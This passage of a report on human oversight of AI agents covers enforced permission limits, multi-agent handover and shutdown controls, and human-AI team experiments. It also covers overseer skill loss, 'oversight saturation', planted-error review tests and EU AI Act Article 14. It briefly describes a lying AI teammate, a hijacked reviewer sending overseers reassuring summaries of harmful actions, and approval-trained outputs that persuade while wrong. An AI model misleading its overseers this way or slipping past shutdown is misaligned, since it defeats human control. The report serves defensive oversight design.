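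Raftari recommends giving each run its own short-lived credentials, valid only for that task. An action should go ahead only if it is on the permitted list, involves a permitted resource, has a low enough risk score and falls within a current authorisation. Software outside the agent's control has to enforce these conditions, because an instruction in the agent's prompt can't stop a network connection.

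Barriers, like judges on a panel, help most when they fail for different reasons. If all the barriers depend on the same password, an attacker who steals it gets past every one. Raftari's framework as a whole is a proposal based on the 2026 incidents, and he sets out experiments that could prove it wrong.

Groups of agents need further limits, because one agent can pass work to another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends narrowing permissions at each handover and rechecking authority before every privileged action. Shutting down an agent should also shut down any agents it has started. A time limit on each agent stops any that the shutdown misses.

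A person sets access limits before the agent starts, so she has plenty of time to decide on them. An attacker then has to work within the agent's permissions, find a flaw in the barrier, or persuade someone to widen the limits. The last route brings back approval fatigue, especially if users have to request exceptions several times a day. Access limits are one form of the prevention that Marcus Hutchins advocates, and they are useful whether an attack is fast or slow.

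### Experiments on teams of people and AI

Adding a person to a good program doesn't necessarily improve the result. *Bounded Reasoning*, the study in which people defended six machines, cites a large review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) whose main finding was that, on average, combinations of people and AI failed to beat the better of the two working alone, mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. The review did find gains where people alone outperformed the AI, and losses where the AI outperformed them.

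That matches the test with planted commands, in which testers added only 6 blocks to the program's 937. A person is more likely to help if she has information the program lacks, such as who owns a code branch, than if she just takes a second look at the same line of text.

Du and colleagues (2025) gave people an automated partner in a network defence game. Teams did best with a cognitive agent, a program that chose its actions based on remembered outcomes, worse with a partner that followed simple rules, and worst with one that acted at random. The quality of the partner therefore matters, but this comparison doesn't show that a person should be on the team.

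Musaffar and colleagues (2025) found that an AI teammate trained to lie could lower a team's score over successive rounds. An attacker who gained control of an automated reviewer might do similar damage by having it send the human overseer reassuring summaries of harmful actions.

Gonzalez and Heidari (2025) argue for designing teams in which people and AI complement each other when making decisions in changing conditions. They don't test whether such teams defend networks better.

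### Whether agents weaken their overseers

All these designs need a person who can still judge the cases she receives. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because working with agents gradually takes that ability away. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the details, yet she must step in when something unusual happens.

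They also describe a feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because its explanation reads well, and developers treat that approval as a sign of success. Training on such signals then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. Wen and colleagues observed the same process when training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing, but in this loop the reviewers also get worse.

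The evidence for the loop as a whole is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older automation, studies of chatbots, and developers' accounts of their own work with agents. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not measure how well anyone reviews an agent's commands. A stronger test would be to follow the same overseers for months and regularly measure how many planted errors they catch.

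Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to overseeing agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They accept that better explanations and displays would help, but think organisations also need to change how people work. Among other measures, they recommend that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, take breaks, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. They would also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits from a quick approval.

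### Oversight saturation

In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. Each added agent makes it harder to keep up. Overseers in this position tend to trust the output too readily, then approve it by reflex, and may eventually stop paying attention. Saturation can last a long time before a failure reveals it.

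Reading each agent's log may not be enough. When several agents plan together, the reasons for a decision are spread across their messages, so each step can look sensible while the combined result is harmful. Reid and colleagues suggest that every handover include a short, readable record of the goal, the task and the agents involved.

They also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When prompts exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. An organisation can test whether reviewers are coping by planting known errors and comparing how many they catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when they have enough time.

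A test that uses planted errors to detect a decline in a reviewer's catch rate needs many of them. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 86%, so a moderate decline would be hard to detect. But planting many errors makes hostile items more common than in real work, which can raise the catch rate during the test.

Raftari responds to saturation by arguing that people can remain accountable without approving every routine action. Named people should instead set the limits, make sure that software enforces them, investigate exceptions, and answer for foreseeable harm. They need enough information to judge an exception and the authority to stop the agent.

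This fits the evidence on attention better than constant approval does, but it doesn't fully answer Mitchell and colleagues' objection. Someone who sees only the exceptions may lose her sense of what normal activity looks like, and OpenAI's responders saw an exception in June and misjudged it. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving a share of ordinary decisions to people, which would preserve some of that skill. Mitchell and colleagues also support limits on what agents may do without approval, so the two sides disagree less about the design than about how much training and practice people need to make it work.

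### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act allows most of these designs. It requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and operating critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent would usually not count as high-risk.

Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as appropriate, the people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.

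The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it. The article also sets no response time, so whether a stop button is fast enough depends on the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

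These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
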